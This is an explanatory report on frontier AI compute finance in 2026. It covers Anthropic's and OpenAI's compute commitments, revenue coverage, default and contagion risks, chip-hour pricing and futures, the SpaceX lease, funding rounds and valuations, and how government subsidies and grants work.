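| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |
| Amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same categories, with much of the spending running through 2045 |

The October figures come from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which dates the $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025, but Anthropic's accounts for the same day show only $54.6 billion. Anthropic probably signed most of the agreements in early 2026 and listed them in its 2025 accounts as events after the year's end.

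Anthropic redacted its total in October, so outsiders had to estimate it. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK cautioned that this sum mixes fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own November figure of $900.9 billion, reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), is the best available.

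Some of the increase comes from a strategy Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Until now it has rented most of its compute from cloud companies that also compete with it. Under the new strategy, partners provide the land and power for a data centre and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. It began signing these contracts around 30 September 2026, and the payments under five-year leases come to $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic gains independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it takes on more of the risk that the equipment will sit idle.

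Anthropic cannot easily get out of its largest contracts. It owes Google and Amazon more than $220 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. It has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, through 2033 and 2034. Its agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, may be easier to leave. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's prospectus describes one of them, at $1.25 billion a month, as cancellable by either side. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity during a shortage.

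### Whether revenue can cover the payments

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to 30 September 2027. (The 2 November amendment put the sum at $69.8 billion.) If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, the contracted payments would exceed its revenue by $2.9 billion.

Anthropic also pays staff, commissions to cloud companies and other bills. Its operating costs in the third quarter, including computing, were $17.5 billion. If the additional $5 billion of computing costs came on top of the second quarter's $5.6 billion, non-computing costs were about $7 billion, or $28 billion a year. The table treats every contracted payment as due in cash and holds non-computing costs constant.

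| Revenue over the year | Contracted payments | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.2 billion (one-third below the third-quarter pace) | $70.7 billion | $28 billion | $53.5 billion short |
| $67.8 billion (third-quarter pace) | $70.7 billion | $28 billion | $30.9 billion short |
| $99.7 billion (47 percent above it) | $70.7 billion | $28 billion | $1.0 billion left over |

Losing a third of revenue increases the shortfall by 73 percent because the compute bill does not fall with sales. If Anthropic could also cut its contracted payments by a third, its shortfall would be $29.9 billion, slightly less than if revenue had stayed level. The actual shortfall would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because commissions fall with sales and Broadcom may finance some of the rent.

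To break even on these assumptions, Anthropic needs its revenue for the year to be about 46 percent above the third-quarter pace. That is plausible because revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters alone, but growth may not continue at that rate.

After its IPO, Anthropic has reserves of nearly $250 billion and could cover a shortfall of $53.5 billion a year for more than four years. But its bills will rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will average $103 billion a year once delivery is complete. If revenue were still a third below the third-quarter pace by then, the annual shortfall would be about $86 billion, and the full reserve would last less than three years.

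### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so there is no comparable total for it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That is more than Anthropic's total over a shorter period, but Altman's figure is a round number from a year earlier, and some of the deals behind it, such as the 10-gigawatt plan with Nvidia, were not binding.

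More recently, Nvidia forecast that it could earn $600 billion from OpenAI by 2030 by selling it 16 gigawatts of computing, according to Cyprus Mail. That implies well over $100 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was only about $5.7 billion, and its operating loss was 122 percent of revenue, according to unaudited figures from The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. OpenAI has grown since then, and the forecast doesn't oblige it to spend this money, but it would need far more revenue or outside funding to buy that much computing.

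OpenAI also appears to rely more than Anthropic does on other companies' continued willingness to pay. Anthropic has shown that it holds enough cash to cover its next year of commitments, while OpenAI has not disclosed whether it does. OpenAI does have some time to secure funding for the Ohio lease, since most of the site will not open until after 2028.

### What happens if funding dries up

AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and investors who had discussed valuing Anthropic at up to $2 trillion began to discuss $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (Mathur, 2026). Rising interest rates further hurt companies that build data centres. Several delayed or withdrew stock market listings, and investors sold CoreWeave's shares and bonds heavily, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic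 Retracts Massive $70 Billion IPO Details Amid Market Volatility*.

The leading developers could still raise money. OpenAI raised $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic withdraws IPO pricing details showing potential $69.3 billion raise* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed. They closed 17 percent above that price on their first day, although US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

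A developer with plenty of cash can still run short of compute if the companies building its data centers cannot borrow. Late or missing capacity is therefore likely to be the first effect of a funding shortage. The developer usually does not pay for capacity that never arrives, so it spends less, but it also has less compute for research and customers. Anthropic could lend to builders or pay them in advance, but this would use up the cash it holds in reserve against falling sales.

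If a developer's revenue fell, it would probably try to renegotiate before it defaulted. Its supplier would compare the reduced payment with what another tenant would pay. A supplier that is owed $10 billion a year and offered $7 billion would gain by refusing if the next tenant would pay $9 billion, but by accepting if the next tenant would pay only $4 billion. Developers are therefore more likely to get relief when the whole industry is in trouble than when only one of them is.

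If the talks failed, lenders could take over the chips and buildings and look for new tenants or buyers. One developer's default during a shortage might cost them little, because others would want the capacity. Several defaults at once would put large numbers of used chips on the market just as demand fell, and the loans would be worth much less. Guarantors such as Nvidia and Broadcom would then have to pay. A developer close to default may also have reason to make a risky release.

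A struggling developer could also sell itself to a richer company. Anthropic's shareholders cannot force such a sale, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote and a trust elects most of the board, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. But in bankruptcy, creditors and a court would have much more say. The most likely buyers would be the suppliers that already own stakes in developers and have the data centres to run their models. A sale might keep the models and chips in use even if the earlier shareholders lost everything.

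### How far losses could spread

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

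That total does not measure likely losses, because hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and many of their commitments are payments for capacity they expect to use. Weaker borrowers are a more immediate concern. In July the Bank of England reported that AI companies accounted for 41 percent of that year's new US high-yield bonds (those rated below investment grade), excluding bonds that replaced older debt. The Bank also cites an OECD estimate that AI investment's share of private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

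Guarantees change who bears these losses. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told *Fortune* that suppliers' guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider system. If OpenAI and Anthropic both failed, lenders in Ohio would turn to Nvidia for payment, and the owners of Anthropic's leased chips would turn to Broadcom, just after both suppliers had lost major customers.

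The Bank's staff modelled a severe case for its July report. They assumed that investors lose faith in AI profits, that US shares fall 45 percent over six quarters and that the extra interest companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. In the model, UK output falls by 2.2 percent, with about half of the fall due to higher borrowing costs and a little over a third due to lower share prices. The Bank judged that UK banks could withstand a shock of this size because they had passed harsher stress tests.

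The scenario covers the British economy, so it gives little guidance on US lenders, who have financed far more data centres. It also assumes that government bond markets keep working, and the Bank acknowledged that the damage could be greater if they did not. The autumn sell-off was a much milder test. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, but the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. The large developers were still paying their bills, so lenders had not yet found out what the chips and buildings would be worth if those developers stopped paying.

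## How compute and capital are priced and who gets them

Developers that rent computing pay by the chip-hour. The price normally includes the chip's share of the server, network, building, electricity and staff.

Suppose a supplier spends $45,000 on a chip and its share of the equipment and building. If it rents the chip out 80 percent of the time for five years, it sells 35,040 chip-hours and needs $1.28 from each to recover its money. If the chip stays useful for only three years, it needs $2.14. Electricity adds only about 11 cents an hour for a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. These costs affect rental prices most over the long run. In the short run, a supplier with idle chips gains from any rent above its running costs, while one with a queue of customers can charge far more than the chips cost it.

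### Why the length of a contract changes the price

A developer can rent chips on the spot market with little or no commitment, reserve them for some months or a year, or sign for several years. Longer contracts usually cost less per hour because the supplier no longer risks idle chips. A supplier that charges $3 an hour on the spot market but fills only 80 percent of its hours earns $2.40 per available hour, so it gains from any contract that pays more than $2.40 for every hour. In a shortage it might fill 98 percent and earn $2.94, so it has little reason to offer a discount.

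Contract prices also depend on how both sides expect the spot price to change. If they expect it to fall from $3 this year to $2.40 next year and $1.80 the year after, a three-year contract should cost about $2.40, the average of the three. If they expect it to rise, the contract can cost more than renting at the current spot price.

The discount for a longer lease shrinks when chips are scarce, as Chinese quotes from autumn 2026 show. For a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, one supplier asked 87,000 yuan a month on a one-year lease and another asked 84,000 yuan a month on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A customer would save only 3.4 percent a month by committing for four more years. No customer had yet signed the five-year offer, so the 84,000 yuan is only an asking price.

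### Rental prices in 2026

Rents for the H100 rose, although until late 2025 most of the industry expected them to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became available, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The table gives dollars per chip-hour for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, from two data companies, Silicon Data and Ornn.

| Date in 2026 | H100, Silicon Data | B200, Silicon Data | B200, Ornn |
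|---|---|---|---|
| January | Just under $2 | Just under $5 | About $3.00 (derived) |
| Early March | – | – | $2.31 |
| Late April | – | – | $4.95 |
| August | Nearly $3 | $5.50 to $5.80 | – |
| Late October | – | – | About $6.30 to $6.60 (derived) |

Digital Citizen published the Silicon Data figures, and the investor Tunguz published Ornn's for March and April. The derived figures come from two articles about Ornn's data. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that B200 rental prices fell to about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter, so the January price was about $3.00 if $2.31 was the lowest point. It also reports a rise of 111 percent between January and late October, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 120 percent.

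The same two articles differ more on the H100, reporting price increases of 54 and 35 percent. Applying those increases to Silicon Data's January price would give roughly $2.70 to $3.10 for an H100 in late October. Both articles took their data from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and therefore benefits when demand looks strong.

The two B200 price series differ by more than measurement error could explain. In January the chip cost nearly $5 an hour on one and about $3 on the other. Ornn's price was about 65 percent above its January level in late April, while Silicon Data's had risen by less than a fifth by August. Ornn's series follows the spot market, and Silicon Data's combines prices from many kinds of supplier. Spot rental prices for the B200 doubled in 2026, but a developer on an older contract may have seen no increase.

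Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. That is weak evidence that releases cause the jumps, because developers release models so often that almost any price rise would fall close to one.

### Price indexes and futures

Most buyers of compute negotiate privately. When CME Group (2026) announced its plans for compute futures, Carmen Li, the chief executive of Silicon Data, said that two companies could pay wildly different prices for the same capacity and never know who had the better deal. A price index gives buyers a benchmark, and a futures contract based on it would let them fix a price in advance.

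CME Group, which runs several US exchanges, set out the terms in *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for about a month, and buyers can fix prices up to three years ahead. For example, a developer that will need 1,000 H100s for a month next year can buy 1,000 contracts at $3.00 per chip-hour. If the rental price index is then $3.50, the developer pays $365,000 more in rent than planned but receives $365,000 from the contracts. If the index falls to $2.50, the developer saves $365,000 on rent and loses the same amount on the contracts.

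The contracts settle in cash, so they protect the developer against a higher price but do not reserve chips. The protection is also incomplete if the developer's rent moves differently from the index, which is a serious weakness when two indexes can be $2 apart.

杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that compute is an unusual commodity because it cannot be stored. An oil trader can buy a barrel today and deliver it next year, so the futures price of oil cannot rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage. An unused chip-hour is lost, so the futures price of compute would depend mainly on how scarce traders expect chips to be.

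These futures had not begun trading by mid-November 2026. CME had planned to launch them on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for such contracts, extended its review twice. Trading can now begin in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the *Financial Times*. The CFTC worries that a handful of suppliers control an opaque market and could manipulate the prices behind the index. CME's chief executive objected that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

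### Who gets capacity in a shortage

Compute suppliers have raised prices in 2026, but they have also chosen between customers by what those customers offer besides a higher price. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026). For a chip that previously rented at $3 an hour, the minimum commitment rose 3.6-fold, from $26,280 to $94,608. A start-up that might not exist in three years will struggle to commit that much.

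A supplier may reasonably prefer a long contract to a higher hourly price. Three years at $2.80 an hour brings in $73,584 per chip, and the supplier can borrow against the contract. One year at $3.20 an hour brings in $28,032 and leaves the supplier to find another customer for an older chip. Prepayment gives the supplier money to buy more chips and protects it if the customer later fails. Both terms favour developers with a lot of cash, even when a smaller company would pay more per hour.

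Once chips are under contract, a higher bid may not get them. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September a Chinese customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months and found no supplier. That offer was about 15 percent more than the highest rent in the local index. The article also describes a failed bid from a customer who wanted 16 H100 servers but was willing to take 10 servers with the newer H200 chip.

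Who gets capacity also depends on supplier relationships. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million of its TPU chips and well over a gigawatt of capacity by 2026. Google had already invested about $3 billion in the company, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). A customer with such ties to a supplier may also pay less than the listed price, for example when the supplier's warrants work as a rebate.

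Developers pass the shortage on to their users. Tunguz reported in April 2026 that the shortage was causing outages at Anthropic and forcing OpenAI to cancel products. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reports that a leading AI app in China made free users wait a week after reaching their limit and stopped accepting new subscribers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a developer whose new capacity arrives late must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere.

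Developers could raise their prices, but customers can move to a competitor. OpenAI even cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026. Usage limits let a developer keep its listed price while giving each customer less.

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

One of Anthropic's largest suppliers is a direct competitor. SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and built two large data centres for them, Colossus and Colossus II. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said his company did not need all of this capacity. In May 2026, three months after Musk had called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil", Anthropic agreed to rent part of the capacity.

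Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX set a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced for May and June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies then added capacity in several steps until October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times.

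Anthropic is firmly committed to paying much less than the headline figure. The no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, its payments would end by about June 2027. It would then pay at most $21.7 billion from December 2026 onwards (seven months of all the capacity at $3.1 billion a month), or 18 percent of the headline figure.

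The price per chip-hour is harder to work out, because the reported terms do not include the number of chips. Colossus has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Dividing the monthly payment of $1.25 billion among 220,000 chips running 730 hours a month gives $7.78 per chip-hour. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that the first agreement also covered chips at Colossus II, so this figure is too high.

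The electricity supply gives a rough lower limit on the price Anthropic paid per chip-hour. The two sites together had a little more than one gigawatt. If Anthropic had rented a full gigawatt, with as many chips per megawatt as Colossus, it would have had about 733,000 chips and paid around $2.30 per chip-hour. SpaceX kept some of the capacity for itself, and newer chips draw more power, so Anthropic probably had fewer chips and paid more for each. Market rents for the H100 and the B200 both fall within the range of $2.30 to $7.78, so it is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic got a good price.

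For the full $3.1 billion, the number of chips can only be estimated from the payment. That sum would rent about 1.42 million chips for a month at $3 per chip-hour, roughly the H100's rent in August, or about 770,000 at $5.50, roughly the B200's. Either number of chips would need more than a gigawatt at Colossus's ratio of chips to power, so SpaceX must have expanded its sites, or Anthropic pays more than these rents. SpaceX is buying more chips, since Musk said in October that it had secured $40 billion of debt for them.

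Anthropic has reason to pay extra for a contract it can soon leave, especially when the chips are already running. SpaceX can also cancel, but it would lose heavily if it did, because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### How investors price a developer

Before investors buy new shares in a private company, they and the company agree on its value. The pre-money valuation is the value before the investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. In its March 2026 round, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The post-money valuation was therefore $852 billion, and the new shares made up 14.3 percent of the company (122 ÷ 852).

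When a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. A shareholder with 10 percent of OpenAI before the funding round had 8.6 percent afterwards. The stake was still worth $73 billion because the cash raised had increased the company's value. Dilution costs existing shareholders money only if the company sells its new shares for less than they are worth.

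A higher valuation makes capital cheaper for a company. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. If both valuations are post-money, Anthropic gave up 7.9 percent of the company in February and 6.7 percent in May, when it raised more than twice as much.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rounds since 2025

The table leaves out sales of existing shares, which bring the company no money, and investments that suppliers made outside these rounds.

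| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40 billion, paid in stages | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
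| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more possible | $1.25 trillion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (IPO) | $81.3 billion at $83 a share | About $1.3 trillion (derived) |

The last valuation can be calculated from Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Converting Amazon's notes into 1.84 billion shares would raise its stake from 14.7 to 23.8 percent, which implies that Anthropic has about 15.4 billion shares before the conversion. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.28 trillion, or $1.43 trillion including the shares Amazon would receive.

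Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had sought earlier in the year. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors. The amount raised later reached about $91.6 billion, probably because the banks running the sale used their customary option to sell extra shares. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, so Anthropic might have raised up to $13.8 billion more from the original sale, though it could not have been sure of selling as many shares at the higher price.

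In October, OpenAI sought about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion and hurried to get commitments before Anthropic's IPO, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. Investors paid in $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI kept the round open for up to $9 billion more over the following weeks. Even with the full $20 billion, it would have raised about a third less than it wanted, at a valuation more than 10 percent lower.

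Investors paid more for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue than for each dollar of Anthropic's. OpenAI was valued at 25 times its run rate of $50 billion, and Anthropic at about 18 times its run rate of $71 billion. Anthropic counts its partners' share of sales as revenue and OpenAI does not, but this explains little of the gap. If cloud companies keep about 16 percent of the roughly half of Anthropic's sales that pass through them, excluding their share raises Anthropic's multiple only to about 19.5. Expected growth may explain more. OpenAI told investors that its run rate would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would lower its multiple to 18.

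Anthropic's valuation rose much faster than the price of compute. In February, 1 percent of the company was worth $3.8 billion, enough to buy 1.9 billion H100-hours at $2 each. In November, 1 percent was worth $12.8 billion, enough to buy about 4.3 billion at $3 each.

### Whether more money raises valuations

Valuations can rise because a company's prospects improve or because more investors are competing for the same shares. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner tried to separate these causes in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), using more than 4,000 venture capital investments in young private companies in the United States between 1987 and 1995. For each investment, they compared the company's valuation with how much new money had recently flowed into venture funds, controlling for factors such as the company's age, industry and stage of development and the level of the stock market.

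Gompers and Lerner estimated that when inflows to venture capital funds doubled, valuations rose by 7 to 21 percent. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture capital activity. Companies funded during the boom were no more likely to succeed than those funded in leaner years. If investors had paid more because prospects were better, the boom-time companies should have done better. Gompers and Lerner concluded that investors were competing for a limited number of attractive companies.

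An effect of that size could not explain much of the 5.3-fold rise in Anthropic's valuation between September 2025 and May 2026. Even if valuations rose 21 percent with each doubling of inflows, inflows would have had to grow about 400-fold to produce that increase. Revenue growth explains it much better. In October 2025 Anthropic was reportedly on track for $9 billion a year, and by May 2026 its run rate was about $47 billion, 5.2 times as much. Investors therefore valued each dollar of revenue about the same at both valuations.

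However, the estimate may not apply to companies this large. Gompers and Lerner studied thousands of small companies and the specialised funds that invested in them. Two developers are too few for a similar statistical test, and their investors include chip makers that also profit from selling them chips. The effect could be stronger than in the 1990s because investors have very few leading developers to choose from, or weaker because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars can meet extra demand by selling more shares instead of raising the price.

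OpenAI and Anthropic competed for investors in autumn 2026, approaching many of the same funds within weeks of each other. Other companies postponed their own listings to avoid competing with Anthropic's. Both developers accepted lower valuations than they had wanted. Competition for a limited pool of money could explain this, but so could rising interest rates, falling technology shares, or Anthropic's third-quarter results, which had disappointed some investors.

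## Public money and state support

Governments also provide money and compute for AI, but few of their programmes are large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Their support is a subsidy only if the state accepts worse terms than a private supplier or investor would. A grant is therefore always a subsidy, but a share purchase at the market price by a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings for profit, is not.

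### Forms of support and who receives them

The table gives one case of each form. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports the Beijing figures.

| Form | What it changes | Case and size | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for work, with no repayment | UK, £282 million for shared datasets and automated laboratories | Builders of shared research resources |
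| Public computer | Provides chips without commercial rent | UK, up to 1 million chip-hours on the national AI Research Resource | Start-ups |
| Subsidised chip-hours | Lowers the price of compute | Beijing, RMB 100 million (about $14 million) a year, for up to 30 percent of compute costs | Companies that offer services based on large models |
| Tax relief | Lets buyers of equipment pay tax later | US, full deduction in the year of purchase, with no overall cap | Profitable data-centre owners |
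| State equity | Provides capital in return for shares | UK Sovereign AI Fund, £500 million | Start-ups |
| Public loan or guarantee | Lowers the cost of borrowing | US Energy Department, $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor | Constellation, which will sell the power to Microsoft |
| Government purchase | Adds revenue | US Defense Department, contracts of up to $200 million each, agreed in 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
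| Sovereign wealth fund | Adds capital at the market price | Singapore's GIC, joint leader of Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 | Frontier developers |

The British and Chinese programmes mainly help smaller companies. The UK fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, and its total of £500 million (about $675 million) equals 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. A million chip-hours is enough to run 114 chips for a year, or to run the million chips that Google agreed to supply to Anthropic for one hour. The annual budget of Beijing's programme would have covered about seven hours of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026.

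The same sums can be large for a start-up. If an eight-chip H100 server rents for 87,000 yuan a month, Beijing's budget can cover 30 percent of the rent on about 2,550 chips for a year. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a company's compute costs, enough to pay half the rent on about 7,700 chips at the same rate. India's national AI programme, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, offered chips to start-ups and researchers in 2025 for around 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour.

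The European Union's plan is closer to frontier scale. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even so, each would have fewer than half as many chips as SpaceX's Colossus.

US tax relief is much larger in total, but it helps developers less directly. A company that buys $10 billion of chips can deduct the whole price at once and save $2.1 billion in federal tax at the 21 percent rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same amount over that period. At 8 percent interest, getting the money early is worth about $290 million, or 2.9 percent of the price. A developer that makes a loss has no tax bill to reduce, so it benefits only if the company that leases it the chips passes on some of the saving.

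A government can also help by deciding who gets scarce electricity. In July 2026, Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* that the US government controlled the power for the Ohio site that OpenAI later leased. Japan was funding the power separately under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who got it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. In 2026 such a decision could help a leading developer more than a grant, because capacity was scarcer than money.

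States put billions of dollars into frontier developers mainly through sovereign wealth funds. Besides GIC, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These funds bought shares alongside private investors, so the developers received no obvious discount on capital. The funds may still have made capital cheaper by adding to demand for a few companies' shares, as inflows to venture funds did in the study by Gompers and Lerner.

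### When compute subsidies repay their cost

Qian and colleagues built an economic model to test whether subsidised compute is worth its cost to the public. It has one provider of a large AI model and two competing companies that adapt the AI model for their own products, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters did with OpenAI's models for legal work. Each company prepares some of its own data, and the provider trains the AI model further on that data (fine-tuning).

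If a company uses V units of data, the quality of its product rises by V. Preparing the data costs the company c<sub>V</sub>V², and fine-tuning costs the provider c<sub>F</sub>V² in compute, so doubling the data quadruples both costs. The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished model. The companies then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality and set their own prices. Demand for a product rises linearly with its quality and falls linearly with its price.

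When the government pays a share of an AI provider's compute costs, the provider charges companies less for fine-tuning, so they use more data and sell better products. This subsidy always increases consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

However, the subsidy is worth its cost only if consumers gain more than the government spends. Qian and colleagues prove that this requires c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> to be below a threshold. Above the threshold, the companies add little data even with the subsidy, and the government pays towards fine-tuning that they would have bought anyway. Below it, the subsidy can still cost more than consumers gain if the government sets the rate too high.

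If the two companies do not compete for the same buyers, the model can be solved by hand. Suppose the product's quality before fine-tuning is 9, and let K = (1 − x)c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub>. Each company then uses V = 10/(4K − 2) units of data and sells KV units of its product. Total consumer surplus is (KV)², the subsidy costs 2xc<sub>F</sub>V², and the threshold is 1.

| Costs before the subsidy | Subsidy rate | Government spends | Consumers gain | Provider gains |
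|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: c<sub>F</sub> = 0.2, c<sub>V</sub> = 0.3 | 25 percent | 10.0 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Low | 50 percent | 31.3 | 32.1 | 20.8 |
| Low | 75 percent | 83.3 | 72.9 | 41.7 |
| High: c<sub>F</sub> = 0.6, c<sub>V</sub> = 0.3 | 25 percent | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

These numbers are illustrative, so Beijing and Shenzhen can't use them to judge whether their rates are too high. They do show that whether the gains exceed the spending can depend on whose gains are counted. In the high-cost case, consumers gain less than the 6.2 the government spends, but consumers and the provider together gain 9.3. A government might reasonably ignore the provider's profit if the provider's shareholders live abroad.

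A subsidy benefits the provider in every version of the economic model. When compute costs are high, the subsidy can hurt the companies that buy from the provider, because they spend more on data and may also pay more for each use of the AI model.

Qian and colleagues recommend compute subsidies for fields such as healthcare, where preparing data is expensive. This contradicts their formal proof, which supports subsidies only where costs are low and is a better guide than the recommendation.

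The economic model covers fine-tuning, not the much larger training runs that produce frontier AI systems. It also assumes that the provider can always get more chips. In a shortage, a subsidy may raise chip rents instead of the amount of computing available. If the supply of chips is fixed and every customer receives a 30 percent subsidy, suppliers can raise rents by 43 percent without any customer paying more than before. If only some customers receive the subsidy, they can outbid the others, but the total amount of computing stays the same.

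### When grants add research

A grant adds research only if the recipient would not have done the work with private money. Howell (2017) tested this in *Financing Innovation* by studying small energy companies that applied for research grants from the US Energy Department. The grants provide about $150,000 for early work and then up to $1 million for a larger demonstration.

Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, which a separate office decides. A company just above the cutoff should therefore closely resemble one just below it, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners.

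*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), which was later revised, found that early grants on average attracted private money instead of replacing it. A grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, or about one additional venture-backed company for every 11 grants, which together cost roughly $1.7 million. It also raised the chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent.

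*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 grant applicants between 1995 and 2013. Early grants raised employment by 19 percent, revenue by 15 percent, and patenting, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250 percent.

The $1 million grants increased patenting, but far less per dollar than the smaller grants, and had no measurable effect on employment or revenue. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that almost 40 percent of early winners never applied for the larger grant. Many of those companies had already raised venture capital. Grants appeared to replace private investment at larger companies that won repeatedly.

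Howell's evidence suggests that the early grants helped companies by paying for prototypes, which let investors see whether a technology worked. The official ranks did not predict which companies would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat a grant as a mark of quality. A small AI company might benefit in the same way. At $3 per chip-hour, $150,000 would rent 68 chips for a month, enough to test some new training methods but far too few to train a frontier model.

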